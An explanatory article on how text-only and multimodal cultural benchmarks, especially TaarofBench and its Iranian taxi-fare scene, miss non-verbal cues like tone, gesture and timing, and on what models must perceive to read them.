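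However, the endings alone do not show whether someone is being polite, because Koreans can also use them sarcastically. Brown and Winter (2019), in *Multimodal indexicality in Korean*, compared how the same television drama characters behaved when speaking to a superior (92 scenes) and to a close friend (62 scenes). The characters were less relaxed with superiors, holding themselves upright, facing the other person directly, and gesturing and touching less. The dramas were scripted, but Brown and Winter point out that scripts often leave body language to the actors, who have to make it recognizable to viewers.

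The voice also changes with formality. Winter and Grawunder, in *The phonetic profile of Korean formal and informal speech registers*, found that formal Korean speech was slower, lower in pitch and less variable. In *Phonetics and politeness* (Brown, Winter and colleagues), Korean listeners heard fragments without any verbal sign of respect and still identified the intended level of respect about 70% of the time. *Cross-cultural multimodal politeness* reports that deferential Japanese speech is also quieter, breathier and steadier, but not consistently lower in pitch.

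In most of these recordings, people spoke to an imagined listener. For *Prosodic features of polite speech*, Brown, Oh and Idemaru instead had 14 Koreans talk to a real superior and a real friend. Their deferential speech was again lower in pitch, with quieter final syllables, but some measures of voice quality changed in the opposite direction from earlier studies. A model that learned a single "polite Korean voice" from laboratory recordings might therefore do badly on real conversations.

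Germans make similar changes, which fits poorly with Hall's scale because he placed Germany at the other end. For *Acoustic correlates of politeness* (Grawunder and Winter, 2010), 16 Koreans and nine German women left voicemail messages and acted out conversations with a friend and a professor. Fifteen of the 16 Koreans and eight of the nine Germans lowered their pitch in polite speech, and most people in both groups also spoke more quietly. The change was easier to hear in the Koreans, so the two cultures may still differ in degree.

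Outsiders can also hear some of it. Seven English speakers who knew no Korean listened to pairs of polite and informal Korean sentences and identified the politeness level about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Rethinking the frequency code* (Winter, Oh and colleagues, 2021) combined results from 101 speakers of seven languages and found that polite speech was lower in pitch on average. It also lists an earlier study in which Korean, German and American speakers all used a higher pitch with a friend than with a professor. But 11 Russian women in another study spoke at a higher pitch when being polite, so the direction of the change is not universal.

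There is less evidence on taarof. The chapter *Multimodal manifestation of ta’ârof in Persian* reports that age and gender influenced the gestures people used to show politeness on the talk show. A test with one "correct" Iranian gesture would therefore be too simple. The chapter covers greetings, where sincerity matters less than in an offer of a free ride, and does not compare them with greetings in another culture.

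### How much of Hall's claim holds up

The best-supported claim is that some groups of East Asian and Filipino listeners notice tone more than North Americans do when tone and words conflict. The evidence that speakers in high-context cultures convey more through the voice and body is much weaker. Germans and Americans also adjust their voices to show respect, and Isaacs and Clark's American students mentioned pauses and intonation when they described insincere invitations. These findings don't justify ranking nations, and none of the experiments described here that set words against tone included Persian speakers.

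Text-only tests therefore probably leave out something important for every culture, and how much they leave out may depend more on the type of conversation than on the country. With taarof, for example, native Persian speakers gave the expected response in most of Gohari Sadr and colleagues' written scenes because they already knew the ritual. That knowledge is context in Hall's sense. A passenger can use it to answer the driver's first offer but not to decide when to stop insisting, and the driver's tone may matter more for that decision.

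## What do text-only cultural benchmarks test, and what do they leave out?

Most written cultural tests measure what a model knows about customs, and fewer measure whether it can use that knowledge in a described situation. In both kinds, the test writer usually describes the setting, the people and what they say, but either leaves out how they say it or interprets it for the model.

### Facts, values and norms

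The simplest tests cover everyday facts. For *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked people in 16 countries and regions, including Iran, the same 500 questions, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" Five local people normally answered each question, and a model's answer counts as correct if it matches one of theirs. When the questions were in the local language, models averaged 79% for the United States, 51% for Iran and 12% for Ethiopia. The topics are food, sport, family, education, holidays and work, so the test shows whether a model has learned about daily life in a place but covers little about how people there communicate.

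*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) covers more of social life, with 1,696 English questions about 45 countries and regions. Some are about gestures, such as how young Yoruba people in Nigeria traditionally greet their elders. Another is about how diners in a Hong Kong restaurant signal that they want more water for their tea, and the options include taking the lid off the teapot, pointing at the pot and holding up a cup. A model needs to know such conventions, but here it only has to pick a description from a list, whereas a waiter in Hong Kong has to notice the open teapot on a crowded table.

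The answer format also makes a large difference to scores. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, scored 90% on the multiple-choice version, close to the human score of 92%, but only 61% when it had to judge each of the four options separately and get all of them right. Chiu and colleagues found that a simple program could score 40% on the multiple-choice version, compared with 25% for guessing, by choosing the option most closely associated with the country's name without using the question.

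Other tests concern values, which are more abstract than norms. Some researchers give models questionnaires such as the World Values Survey to see whose values the answers resemble. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) instead tests whether models can apply values and norms to 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. In one story, Alice uses her right hand to offer Mark a plate of food at a dinner, and the model must judge whether this is socially acceptable. The prompt may give only the country, India, or it may add the value behind the custom, respect for other people and their beliefs. The easiest version gives the norm itself, that people should pass objects with the right hand or both hands.

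Even when given the norm, the best models scored below 82%, compared with over 95% for people. When given only the country and the value, models scored below 60%, while people scored above 90%. The second human score is less certain because it comes from only 36 stories about three countries.

*CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) combines cultural facts with practical reasoning in 2,610 items across 14 languages. One Chinese item is about flowers for a festival in late August. To give a suitable answer, the model has to identify the festival and combine its customs with the meanings of different flowers. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search scored highest, at 44%. Without web search, it and GPT-5 each scored about 38%.

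Those models were among the leaders in August 2025, but their low scores partly reflect how the researchers chose the items. Annotators tried to make an item harder if at least two of three earlier models could answer it, and the final test excludes any item that all 15 model set-ups got right. A score of 44% therefore doesn't mean the model would fail most ordinary cultural questions.

Some newer tests use conversations. *SocialCC* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on encounters of several turns and found that they knew more about cultures than they could apply. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) gave models a simulated user's earlier chats, from which they had to infer the user's customs before answering a health question. GPT-5.2 adapted its advice only 6.5% of the time when the user followed a norm, but gave suitable advice 52% of the time when the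 user rejected one. However, it managed 47% in the latter case without seeing the chats, so most of that success required no inference about the user. The scores are also rough, because GPT-5.2 marked the answers and agreed with two human annotators only 64% and 62% of the time.

### How TaarofBench works

Gohari Sadr and colleagues published TaarofBench in September 2025 to test what models do in a conversation. The model plays a character and writes the next line itself instead of picking an answer from a list. The researchers identified 30 types of taarof in 15 academic and cultural sources, wrote scenes based on them, and had GPT-4 produce two variations of each scene, for 450 in total. Five native Persian speakers with relevant expertise reviewed them all. Iranians would expect taarof in 70% of the scenes and find it out of place in the other 30%. For example, a chief executive could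 offend an employee by declining a special tea.

Each scene is a tuple, meaning a fixed list of parts. The taxi scene fits into it as follows.

| Part | What it contains | In the taxi scene |
|---|---|---|
| E | The environment | A taxi in Iran |
| Rᵤ | The user's role | The driver |
| Rₘ | The model's role | The passenger |
| C | The context | The ride has just ended |
| U | The user's words | "Be my guest this time" |
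| Aₑₓₚ | The expected response | Insist on paying |

The model being tested receives everything except the expected response. GPT-4, acting as the judge, then receives the whole scene, the model's reply and the expected response, and answers yes or no to the question "Does Person B's response meet the expectation?" Judging the reply doesn't require a very good understanding of taarof, because GPT-4 can compare it with the expected response. When the researchers marked 50 replies by hand, they agreed with GPT-4 on 94% of them.

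The researchers also gave 30 of the scenes to 33 people, 11 in each of three groups. One group was heritage speakers, who have a family connection to Persian but are less immersed in it than native speakers.

| Group | Correct when taarof is expected | Correct when taarof is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Five models, with English prompts | 34–42% | 76–93% |
| Non-Iranians | 42% | 82% |
| Heritage speakers | 60% | 87% |
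| Native Persian speakers | 82% | 91% |

The models did about as well as people who didn't know the custom. The models tested were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 trained further on Persian text. All five date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Some later models still struggled with other written tests, CulturALL and CCBENCH, but those tests do not measure taarof.

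Even these older models had evidently learned much about taarof that they often failed to use in English. Translating the scenes into Persian raised GPT-4o's score by 33 percentage points and DeepSeek V3's from 37% to 69%. Lin and colleagues found a similar effect when they translated the CulturALL items into English, which lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 44% to 36%.

Adding 12 sample exchanges to the prompt also raised Llama 3's score on scenes that called for taarof from 37% to 58%. The researchers then trained the model further on pairs of suitable and unsuitable replies, a method called direct preference optimization. Its score rose to 79%, close to that of native speakers.

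This improvement may not mean that the model understood taarof nearly as well as they did. The percentages imply that the test set had only 78 scenes of this kind. If the model had trained on one version of a scene, the researchers kept the other versions out of the test set. But the 450 scenes covered 30 types of taarof, so many test scenes must still have called for a familiar move, such as declining a first offer or playing down a compliment. In one scene, a friend at a cinema offers to buy the popcorn. The trained model insisted on paying because "You're a guest in our home." GPT-4 accepted the reply because insisting was the expected response, although the reason makes no sense in a cinema.

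A classifier called Polite Guard rated 84% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 42% met Iranian expectations of taarof. In one scene, a co-worker offers to share their lunch, and the model thanks them and says it would love to try some, instead of declining first as taarof expects.

*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) criticizes TaarofBench as too narrow, arguing that assessing a model's cultural alignment requires a much wider range of material than politeness conventions. That is a fair objection to using TaarofBench to measure a model's knowledge of Iran, but the benchmark's narrow focus makes it easier to see what a written scene can and cannot include.

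### What the taxi scene leaves out

The tuple has no field for how the driver makes his offer. The context is free text and could describe his manner, but in the taxi scene it mentions only the end of the ride. The scene leaves out whether he hesitated before speaking, looked at the passenger, or was already holding out his hand for the fare.

None of this matters much for the passenger's first reply, so the researchers could specify a single expected response. If the right reply had depended on his manner, the Persian speakers who reviewed the scene could not have agreed on it from the text.

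Written tests may favour customs that are easy to judge from words alone. CulturalBench includes a question only if at least four of five local people agree on the answer. A question whose answer is "it depends how he says it" would probably fail that requirement. This rule makes the remaining questions more reliable, but it also removes many situations in which a non-verbal cue would decide the answer.

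TaarofBench stops after one reply, so the model never has to judge, for example, whether a driver who refuses the money again is sincere. Gohari Sadr and colleagues acknowledge this and partly make up for it with scenes from different stages of the ritual. In 44% of the scenes the model should begin the exchange, in 26% recognize a ritual phrase, and in 31% continue an exchange that the user has begun.

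One scene starts after a guest has already declined chocolate a couple of times because they are full. The host says, "I won't take no for an answer. Just try one piece." The expected response is to accept out of respect. One non-Iranian participant answered, "Excuse me? I said no!" The researchers plausibly attribute this to unfamiliarity with taarof, but the participant had only the written words, which could come from a warm host or an overbearing one. A guest in the room would hear the difference, and even someone who knew nothing about taarof might take the remark well from a smiling host.

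The instructions to the models also include the sentence "Assume you have all the necessary information to respond appropriately." This keeps the role-play moving and prevents a model from avoiding the task by asking questions. But a model cannot ask how the driver sounded without ignoring the instructions, even though a good human adviser might ask that.

This format could test how a cue affects a model's response. To study gender, the researchers wrote 110 pairs of scenes that differed only in one character's gender. GPT-4o gave the expected response 44% of the time when the user was a woman and 31% when the user was a man, and the models sometimes justified their replies with stereotypes such as "men should pay". The researchers did not vary delivery in the same way, though they could have, for example by comparing a driver who answers immediately with one who hesitates.

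### Absent, described and unscored cues

A written test can lose a non-verbal cue if its author leaves the cue out, describes it so that the model doesn't have to perceive it, or ignores it in the model's own reply.

Losing a cue like the driver's tone is especially serious for mock politeness, in which someone uses polite words to insult another person. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) presents a test of mock politeness based on a television drama. Its sources are the screenplay, fan commentary, a recap podcast and a novel, all under copyright. The released test contains annotations and short quotations but no video or audio, so anyone who uses only the released material lacks the actors' voices and faces, which could show how they meant to deliver each line.

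To build CCBENCH, Varadarajan and colleagues used a language model to extract norms from profiles of six cultures, and told it that many norms about communication would not apply to an AI. In their instructions for checking the simulated chats, they cite avoiding eye contact and staying silent around elders as examples of norms that cannot be inferred from text.

Their final list nevertheless includes norms that depend on such cues. A Burmese user may fall silent or giggle when a topic is embarrassing. A Māori user may pause to think and expect the AI not to fill the silence, which a typed exchange cannot easily represent. In several of the cultural profiles, people say "yes" to show that they are listening, not necessarily that they agree. In person, a doctor might notice that the "yes" sounds hesitant or comes too quickly, but a model reading a chat has to infer this from the wording and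 from how often "yes" appears.

Other scenes include non-verbal cues, but only as written descriptions. In one TaarofBench scene, a professor and a student arrive at a meeting, and the professor says, "Please have a seat." The text adds, "I point at the bigger and better chair." A student in the room would have to notice the gesture, see which chair the professor meant, and realize it was the better one. The description gives the model all of this information, so the model only has to know that the more senior person should get the best seat.

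Describing a cue can also reveal that it is important. In a story about a dinner, a writer has little reason to mention which hand Alice used unless it matters. Rao and colleagues reduce this problem by including neutral stories, which neither follow nor break the country's norms, so a detail in the text does not always point to the answer. The writer has still picked out a few details from everything a guest would see and hear at a real dinner.

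Test items that describe cues in words are still useful. If a model interprets a gesture correctly when it is described but not when it is shown, the problem is probably perception. Researchers can check this by presenting the same norm in both forms, and the NormViz dataset, which turns written norms into images, can help. The wording matters, though, because a description can give away the interpretation. "The driver offers half-heartedly" does this, while "the driver pauses for two seconds" leaves the model to interpret the pause.

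A benchmark can also leave the model's own non-verbal behaviour unscored. Before its extra training, Llama 3 replied to the professor, "Thank you, professor. \*bows slightly\*". GPT-4 judged the reply inappropriate, but the expectation it had to apply concerned only who should get the better chair, not whether or how a student in Iran should bow in this situation. A text-only model can only describe a bow, but if the model controlled an animated character or a robot, the professor could see and judge the bow itself.

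Tone of voice would raise the same issue. A passenger who says "No, I couldn't possibly" in a bored voice while putting their wallet away has used suitable words but has not insisted convincingly on paying. TaarofBench would mark the words as correct, but it could not show whether a voice assistant had said them in a tone an Iranian would find courteous.

### When is text enough?

Gohari Sadr and colleagues argue that their text-only approach isolates the verbal side of cultural competence. Their human results partly support this. Native speakers also worked from written scenes and still gave the expected response 82% of the time when taarof was appropriate, so the missing voices and faces alone cannot explain the models' much lower scores. In a test with recordings, it would be harder to tell whether a model had misheard a speaker or misunderstood the custom.

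Text is also cheap and easy to control. Myung and colleagues could reuse their questions by changing the country and translating them, while Gohari Sadr and colleagues could change the language or a character's gender without changing the rest of the scene. Filming 450 scenes would require actors, whose accents, ages and acting skills would introduce further differences. Researchers can give every new model the same written scenes and mark the replies more consistently against fixed expected responses.

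Another argument for text-only tests is that many people communicate with AI systems by typing. If a user types "Be my guest", the model has no tone of voice to interpret. A written test therefore suits a system that drafts emails or replies to text messages, although such messages can contain cues of their own, such as emoji.

The argument is weaker when someone types a question about a spoken conversation. A traveller might write, "My driver says the ride is free. Should I still pay?" A model that does well on TaarofBench would advise them to insist on paying. That is a good first answer, but the traveller has heard the driver's voice and seen his face, and could describe them if the model asked. A better text-only test could reward the model for asking about these cues when the answer depends on them.

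The argument mostly fails for a voice assistant, an interpreter or a system that watches video. These systems receive the driver's tone or expression, and some also produce a tone of their own. A score on a written test can show whether they know the ritual, but not whether they can recognize a sincere offer or respond in a suitable voice.

People also cannot fully separate words from delivery. Those who read "Be my guest this time" probably imagine a driver saying it in the usual polite way, so the native speakers' score measures how often they gave the expected response to that imagined driver. With a real recording, they might agree more because they had more information, or less because they interpreted his manner differently, but the written results don't show which.

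Gohari Sadr and colleagues list the lack of non-verbal cues among their limitations and suggest adding visual or auditory material in future. Lin and colleagues say that CulturALL leaves out gestures, visual symbols and sounds, even though these carry significant meaning in cultural interactions. They also accepted only questions with objective answers, so that a model could mark the replies automatically. Even if each question included a video, this restriction would still exclude many cases in which a polite person has to weigh conflicting signals and two native speakers might reasonably disagree about what to do.

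A low score on a written taarof test is therefore more informative than a high one. If a model accepts the free ride in a written test in its users' language, it will probably make the same mistake aloud. But a model that insists on paying in the test could still keep trying to pay a driver who sincerely wants to offer the ride for free.

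## Is it enough to add pictures and spoken questions?

A test can include pictures or sound and still miss non-verbal communication. A photograph of the taxi would turn the taxi scene into a picture question, but it wouldn't show how the driver made his offer. Most picture tests of cultural knowledge are about objects and events. A spoken test can miss just as much if a computer reads the questions aloud.

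### Recognizing objects, events and sounds

CVQA is a test with about 10,000 questions on photographs from 30 countries. In *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn*, Yadav, Tilton and colleagues (2025) discuss one of its photographs, of a rice cake. The questions are about what the cake is called and when people in the Philippines usually sell it. Yadav and colleagues suggest adding others, such as who makes the cake and whether it has religious significance. Those questions would test deeper knowledge of the cake, but not the ability to interpret non-verbal cues.

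CulturalVQA is smaller, with 2,378 questions about 11 countries, and covers similar topics. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026), an overview of more than 50 papers, lists food, dress, artifacts, rituals and other regional details as difficult for models in CulturalVQA, GIMMICK and three similar benchmarks. It also notes that cultural competence depends on interpreting gesture, speech, objects and setting together.

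*GIMMICK*, by Schneider, Holtermann and colleagues, tests models using UNESCO's records of living traditions in 144 countries. One photograph of a festival in Morocco comes with the question "What title is given to the woman wearing the sash in the image?" The answer is "Cherry Queen". Another shows a man looking at an Azerbaijani lute, and the model has to name the instrument, a tar.

A third photograph shows the Saman dance from Indonesia, in which rows of kneeling men clap, slap their chests and twist their heads in time. The movements symbolize the daily life of the Gayo people, but the model only has to name the dance. A question can therefore include a picture of meaningful movement without testing whether the model understands what the movement means.

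GPT-4o drafted the 2,233 picture questions and labelled each with the aspect of culture it covered. It labelled 390 as traditions, 241 as rituals, 96 as food and only one as communication. The labels are rough, and some questions about rituals may involve gestures. But the instructions ruled out abstract answers such as "solidarity", so they would probably have excluded answers like "reluctance" or "respect" too.

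GIMMICK's video questions add little in this respect. Schneider and colleagues made them by replacing the word "image" with "video" and cutting a ten-second clip around the frame that looked most like the original photograph. They removed the sound and gave the models one frame per second, a rate that could easily miss a quick nod.

Recognizing objects is still useful. Someone who mistakes a funeral for a festival will probably behave badly there, and a guest in Iran needs to know which seat is the place of honour. Models also often fail at recognition in these tests. The commercial models in GIMMICK, which date from 2024, answered 30% of the food questions correctly and 8% of those about rituals.

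But naming an object requires much less than understanding a person. A scheme that Yadav and colleagues borrow from the art historian Erwin Panofsky helps explain the difference. At the simplest level, a viewer sees that the taxi driver has a hand on his chest. A viewer who knows the local conventions recognizes a gesture of courtesy. To interpret the scene fully, the viewer must also consider the fare, the setting and the driver's earlier refusals, and may then conclude that he is only being polite. A model can name a tar from its appearance without working out what anyone in the picture means. Yadav and colleagues note that vision-language models remain largely untested on gestures.

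Tests of sound can have the same limitation. *TAU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,794 multiple-choice questions about 702 clips that local people in Taiwan would recognize. Ten Taiwanese annotators helped to build the set, which includes the arrival chime of a Taipei metro line and the sound of the door opening at a FamilyMart shop. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 72% to 74%, compared with 83% to 84% for local people.

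Lin and colleagues tried to ensure that the sound mattered by giving a language model a transcript of each clip and discarding questions it answered correctly significantly more often than chance. Even so, language models given only the question and the options scored 35% to 41%, compared with 25% for guessing. Qwen2-Audio, an audio-language model that was given the clips, scored only about 30%.

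Most of TAU's sample sounds come from devices. The sample closest to a paralinguistic cue is a Taiwanese YouTuber's voice, which the model must match to a type of recording, in this case an influencer's sponsored video. A listener might work this out from the speaker's tone, but might also simply recognize a famous voice.

### The same question as text, picture and speech

*MMA-ASIA* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that asks each question in three forms. *MMAC* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the final version, now called MMAC-bench, which has 27,000 questions about eight Asian countries in ten languages. That total counts each language and form separately. There are about 8,000 different questions, covering nine themes that include food, clothing, buildings, history and daily life.

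In one example, the model sees a picture of West Lake in Hangzhou and has to choose a dish from the city shown. The text version names West Lake instead of showing it. In the spoken version, a synthetic voice reads the text version aloud, while the answer options stay in writing.

Zheng and colleagues report that models did best with text, then images, then speech. Their main comparison includes a separate set of text questions, so comparing the three versions of the same questions is fairer. The table shows accuracy on the English versions, with speech in a neutral accent. The figures are averages across all eight countries, calculated from the published scores.

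| Model | Text | Image | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 56% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 55% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 45% | 40% | 39% |

The order holds on average, though barely for Qwen2.5-Omni. It does not hold in every country. On the questions about Korea, for example, GPT-4o scored 72% with speech and 66% with images. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, so current models may have smaller gaps.

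The gaps measure different things. The picture version requires the model to recognize West Lake, which the text version names. The spoken version also names it, so the model only has to understand the words. When the options were read aloud too, Gemini's score on the Korean questions fell from 72% to 49%. This drop may show how well a model can follow a long spoken question, but it doesn't show whether the model can detect cues in how someone speaks.

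Even the gap between text and images is only partly due to perception. In one picture, a dog in the corner identifies a figure as the Chinese god Erlang Shen, but Qwen2.5-VL-32B overlooked the dog and mistook the figure for Sun Wukong, the Monkey King. A model that misses such details might also miss a driver's outstretched hand.

In other cases, the model recognized the picture but then made up facts about it. Zheng and colleagues took 200 questions where this had happened, all of which the model had answered correctly as text. They removed the picture, kept the model's description of it and let the model continue. It then answered 77 correctly. A low score with images therefore does not prove that a model failed to recognize them.

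### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can also choose the right option by luck or elimination. To detect this, the annotators wrote down the facts needed to answer each question, and the models had to explain their choices. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 then voted on whether each explanation matched those facts. All three were also being tested, so each helped judge its own explanations. GPT-4o's score on the Indian picture questions fell from 46% to 27% when a correct answer required both the right option and a sound explanation.

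Each of the three judges agreed with people on 96% to 98% of 100 sampled English items, but on only 72% to 80% in Tamil, so Zheng and colleagues used the check only in English. The published speech scores are the same with and without the check, which looks like an error, so the check's effect on spoken questions is unclear.

The check improves on multiple choice alone, and a test of non-verbal cues could use something similar, but it would need to establish which cue the model relied on. A model could correctly conclude that the driver's offer was a formality, and explain that taxi drivers usually expect payment, without using any cue from his voice.

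### What the synthetic voice adds

Zheng and colleagues used speech software for nearly all the recordings and asked people to re-record a question only when the software repeatedly failed. They wanted clear pronunciation, "not fluency or naturalness". Reviewers treated misplaced pauses as mistakes and corrected them.

This is sensible for a test of factual knowledge, but it removes what a test of non-verbal communication would need. A synthetic voice has pitch, rhythm and loudness, but here nobody chose them to show respect, reluctance or warmth. A two-second pause before "Be my guest this time" could be a reason to doubt the offer if a real driver said it, but would have been a fault to correct if the software had read it out.

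For the English questions, the researchers used a neutral voice and also copied the accents of speakers from the eight countries. They report that a local accent raised Qwen2.5-Omni's score for six countries and Gemini's for five, and suggest that accents can be useful cultural cues.

After correcting misaligned columns in the published results, the local accent raised the score in 18 comparisons across three models and eight countries, lowered it in five and made no difference in one. The average gain was only 0.7 percentage points. The largest gain was 3.6 points, for Qwen2.5-Omni with a Japanese accent, and the largest loss was 4 points, for the same model with a Mongolian accent. Each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so no single country's result is convincing, but the number of gains makes a slight benefit plausible.

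If the benefit is real, the accent may help simply by indicating which country the question is about. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate an accent with a country because the two occur together in their training data. In GIMMICK, naming the country in writing raised scores on picture questions by around half in most regions, so a hint about the country can help.

Whether using an accent this way counts as competence or stereotyping depends on what the model does when the accent and the question do not match. They always match in MMAC-bench, so the benchmark does not penalise a model that treats every question asked in an Indian accent as a question about India. Outside the test, a woman with that accent might live in London and want to know how colleagues there split a restaurant bill. A competent assistant would answer about London. Researchers could distinguish competence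 from stereotyping by asking the same questions in every accent and checking whether the model's answers shifted towards the speaker's apparent origin.

An accent also differs from a tone that someone adopts for a particular conversation. A driver's Persian accent might suggest that taarof is likely, but the driver would have the same accent whether the offer was sincere or ritual.

### Pictures and emotional reactions

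CEDAR comes closer to testing social understanding, because the model has to judge what a person feels. To build it, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Tears or Cheers?*, looked for situations that lead to different emotions in different cultures. Their main example is a scene with white lanterns, which many people in East Asia associate with mourning but people elsewhere may find peaceful or festive. For each of seven languages, the benchmark has 400 items with an image and 1,166 with text alone. At least five native speakers labelled each item, and the model must choose the majority's answer from 14 emotions.

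Dai and colleagues report that 12 of the 15 models tested on both text and image items did worse on the image items. The other three did slightly or considerably better. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average on each part, with 41% on image items and 47% on text items.

The two parts contain different questions, so these figures do not show that adding an image makes a situation harder to understand. The researchers also kept an image only if GPT-4.5 gave a different answer without it. This ensured that the images mattered, but may have favoured questions on which models were already unsure. In CEDAR, the image replaced part of the description. GIMMICK instead added pictures to the text, and models were better at identifying where a tradition came from when they received its name and pictures than when they received only its name.

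Some CEDAR images may well contain non-verbal cues. GPT-4.5 identified the people, actions and relationships in each image, then removed visible details from the accompanying text, so a model might need to look at someone's face or posture. But the scores do not separate a model's use of these cues from its use of objects such as lanterns. An image generator produced some of the pictures, so any expressions in them reflect how the software depicts people in that situation. Every language group judged the same picture, which tests whether cultures interpret an event differently but not whether they express feelings differently.

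### Delivering a question or carrying a cue

A test can use images or sound to ask a question without including the non-verbal cue it is meant to measure. MMAC-bench uses voice only to ask the question, since the correct answer would be the same if the question were written or spoken in a different tone. A voice carries a cue if saying the same words differently would change the correct answer.

A question can require an image or sound without testing whether a model understands non-verbal cues. Zheng and colleagues had people attempt the picture questions without the pictures, and discarded or revised any that were still answerable. This is an ablation, a test that removes or replaces one input to see how much depends on it. The question about the tar would pass, because nobody can name the instrument without seeing it, but the photograph gives information about an instrument rather than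 about what one person means to another.

For the taxi scene, an actor could record two versions of the driver's second refusal of the money, using the same words but speaking promptly and warmly in one, and flatly after a long pause in the other. If Iranian listeners would accept the free ride after one version but keep insisting on paying after the other, the recordings carry the cue. The two versions would form a contrastive pair, and a model that gave the same advice for both would get one wrong.

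## What would a model have to process to read these cues?

A model can react to a driver's manner only if the cue reaches the part of the system that composes the answer. Suppose a man and his elderly mother reach the end of a taxi ride in Iran. The driver puts a hand on his chest, glances at the mother in the mirror and says "Be my guest this time" more softly than before. A system must complete five steps to interpret the offer.

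| Step | In the taxi |
|---|---|
| Capture | Record the hand, the glance and the voice in enough detail |
| Detection | Notice that the hand moved, the eyes shifted and the voice softened |
| Alignment | Connect all three with the offer, and not with an earlier remark about the traffic |
| Addressee | Work out that the driver is speaking to the mother |
| Norm | Decide what such an offer means from a driver to an older stranger, and how she should reply |

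A single neural network may handle several steps at once, but a mistake in any of them can make the answer wrong. If a model got each step right 90% of the time and its mistakes were unrelated, it would get all five right about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

### From movement to meaning

To judge whether the driver's voice is soft, the system needs to compare it with how he spoke earlier in the ride. It also has to rule out more ordinary explanations for the cues. He may have sounded quieter because he turned his head away from the microphone, and he may have glanced to check the traffic behind him.

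Hand movements are also hard to sort. In *Recognizing Co-Speech Gestures in-the-Wild*, Hegde, Prajwal and Zisserman (2026) started with English-language YouTube videos in which someone said a word that people might act out, such as "spiral" or "massive". Software picked out four-second clips with visible, moving hands, and five annotators judged each of about 162,000 clips. Only 12% contained a gesture that clearly depicted the word. The share was about 68% for "bye" and 1% for "look".

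When meaningful gestures are this rare, even an accurate detector raises many false alarms. One that recognized 90% of the gestures and correctly dismissed 90% of the other clips would still be wrong about 45% of the clips it flagged. It would probably dismiss the driver's gesture, because a hand on the chest expresses courtesy rather than the word "guest", and a system built to match gestures with single words could miss that.

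Gestures also rarely start and end at the same time as the words they accompany. Hegde and colleagues had annotators mark when each gesture started and ended, and kept 17,340 clips on which at least three of them roughly agreed. The gesture began before the word in 97.5% of cases and ended after it in 85.7%. A system that looked at the video only while the driver said "guest" might see a hand already resting on his chest and miss the movement that put it there.

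In Persian, the polite form of "be my guest" has the same verb ending for one respected person as for several people, so his offer could be for the mother alone or for both passengers. His glance could show which, but only if the camera shows his eyes and the system can work out whom he sees in the mirror.

The last step depends on facts that a short clip may not contain, such as whether the driver knows the family or has already refused their money. A test's author has to state these facts or show enough of the ride for the model to work them out.

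### How models take in pictures and sound

Most models that accept images or sound have three main parts, described in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025). An encoder turns a picture or a stretch of sound into lists of numbers. An interface converts these into a form the language model can process alongside words, and the language model produces an answer. If the encoder drops the difference between a relaxed hand and a tense one, the language model can only use the rest of the scene to guess which it was.

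What the encoder keeps depends partly on training. Google DeepMind trained Gemini Omni Flash, which takes text, images, audio and video, on recordings with written captions at different levels of detail. A caption such as "a taxi driver talks to two passengers" does little to help a model learn about the hand on his chest. A more detailed caption might help more if it mentioned the hand.

Not every leading model accepts all these inputs. OpenAI's developer page for GPT-6 Astra, a model from 2026, lists text and images as inputs and marks audio and video "Not supported". A developer who wanted the model to interpret the taxi scene would have to send selected frames as pictures and add a transcript of what the driver said, and those choices would determine which cues the model could receive.

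### How many frames a second?

An ordinary camera records about 25 or 30 frames a second, but a model usually receives far fewer because each frame takes up part of its limited input. Google's Gemini models process text, pictures and sound in units called tokens. A frame takes 66 tokens at low resolution or 258 at higher resolution, and a second of sound takes 32. An hour of low-resolution video with sound therefore takes about 350,000 tokens at one frame a second. At ten frames a second it would take about 2.5 million, but many models can accept only about a million.

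Low frame rates are especially a problem for repeated movements. If someone nods twice a second, a system needs more than two frames for each complete down-and-up movement, or more than four a second, to capture the rhythm. At exactly four, every frame could show the head in the same middle position, so the head would appear still.

Some systems sample a fixed number of frames spread over the whole clip. Suppose a person nods steadily 30 times in 15 seconds and the system samples 32 frames, or about 2.1 a second. Each frame then shows the head at almost the same point in its movement as the frame before, only slightly earlier, so the head appears to sink and rise just twice. At one frame a second, it would appear still. Real nods are less regular, so the frames would probably show a jumble of positions, but the model still couldn't recover the rhythm from them.

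A model that receives one frame a second has an even chance of missing a single nod that lasts half a second. Even if a frame does include the nod, one picture of a lowered head could show a driver agreeing or reading the meter. A hand that rests on the chest for three seconds would appear in about three frames. Slow sampling therefore preserves posture, distance and seating much better than nods, glances and raised eyebrows.

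In late 2026, all Gemini models still sample video at one frame a second by default. Google's documentation warns that this may lose detail in rapid motion, and developers can set a different rate. Most of the tests in Google's *Advancing the frontier of video understanding with Gemini 2.5* used one frame a second up to a maximum of 256 frames. In a ten-minute conversation, that limit would leave one frame every 2.3 seconds.

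On 1 September 2026, Google introduced an alternative for its latest models (Doshi and Lučić, 2026, *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*). In this mode, the model chooses which parts of a video to inspect and at what frame rate. Android Authority reports that it can pinpoint split-second changes and count physical movements, which would help with nods. But the model has to identify a moment as potentially important before it looks more closely. For example, it has a reason to examine the driver's face if asked "Does the driver mean it?" but not if asked only what he said.

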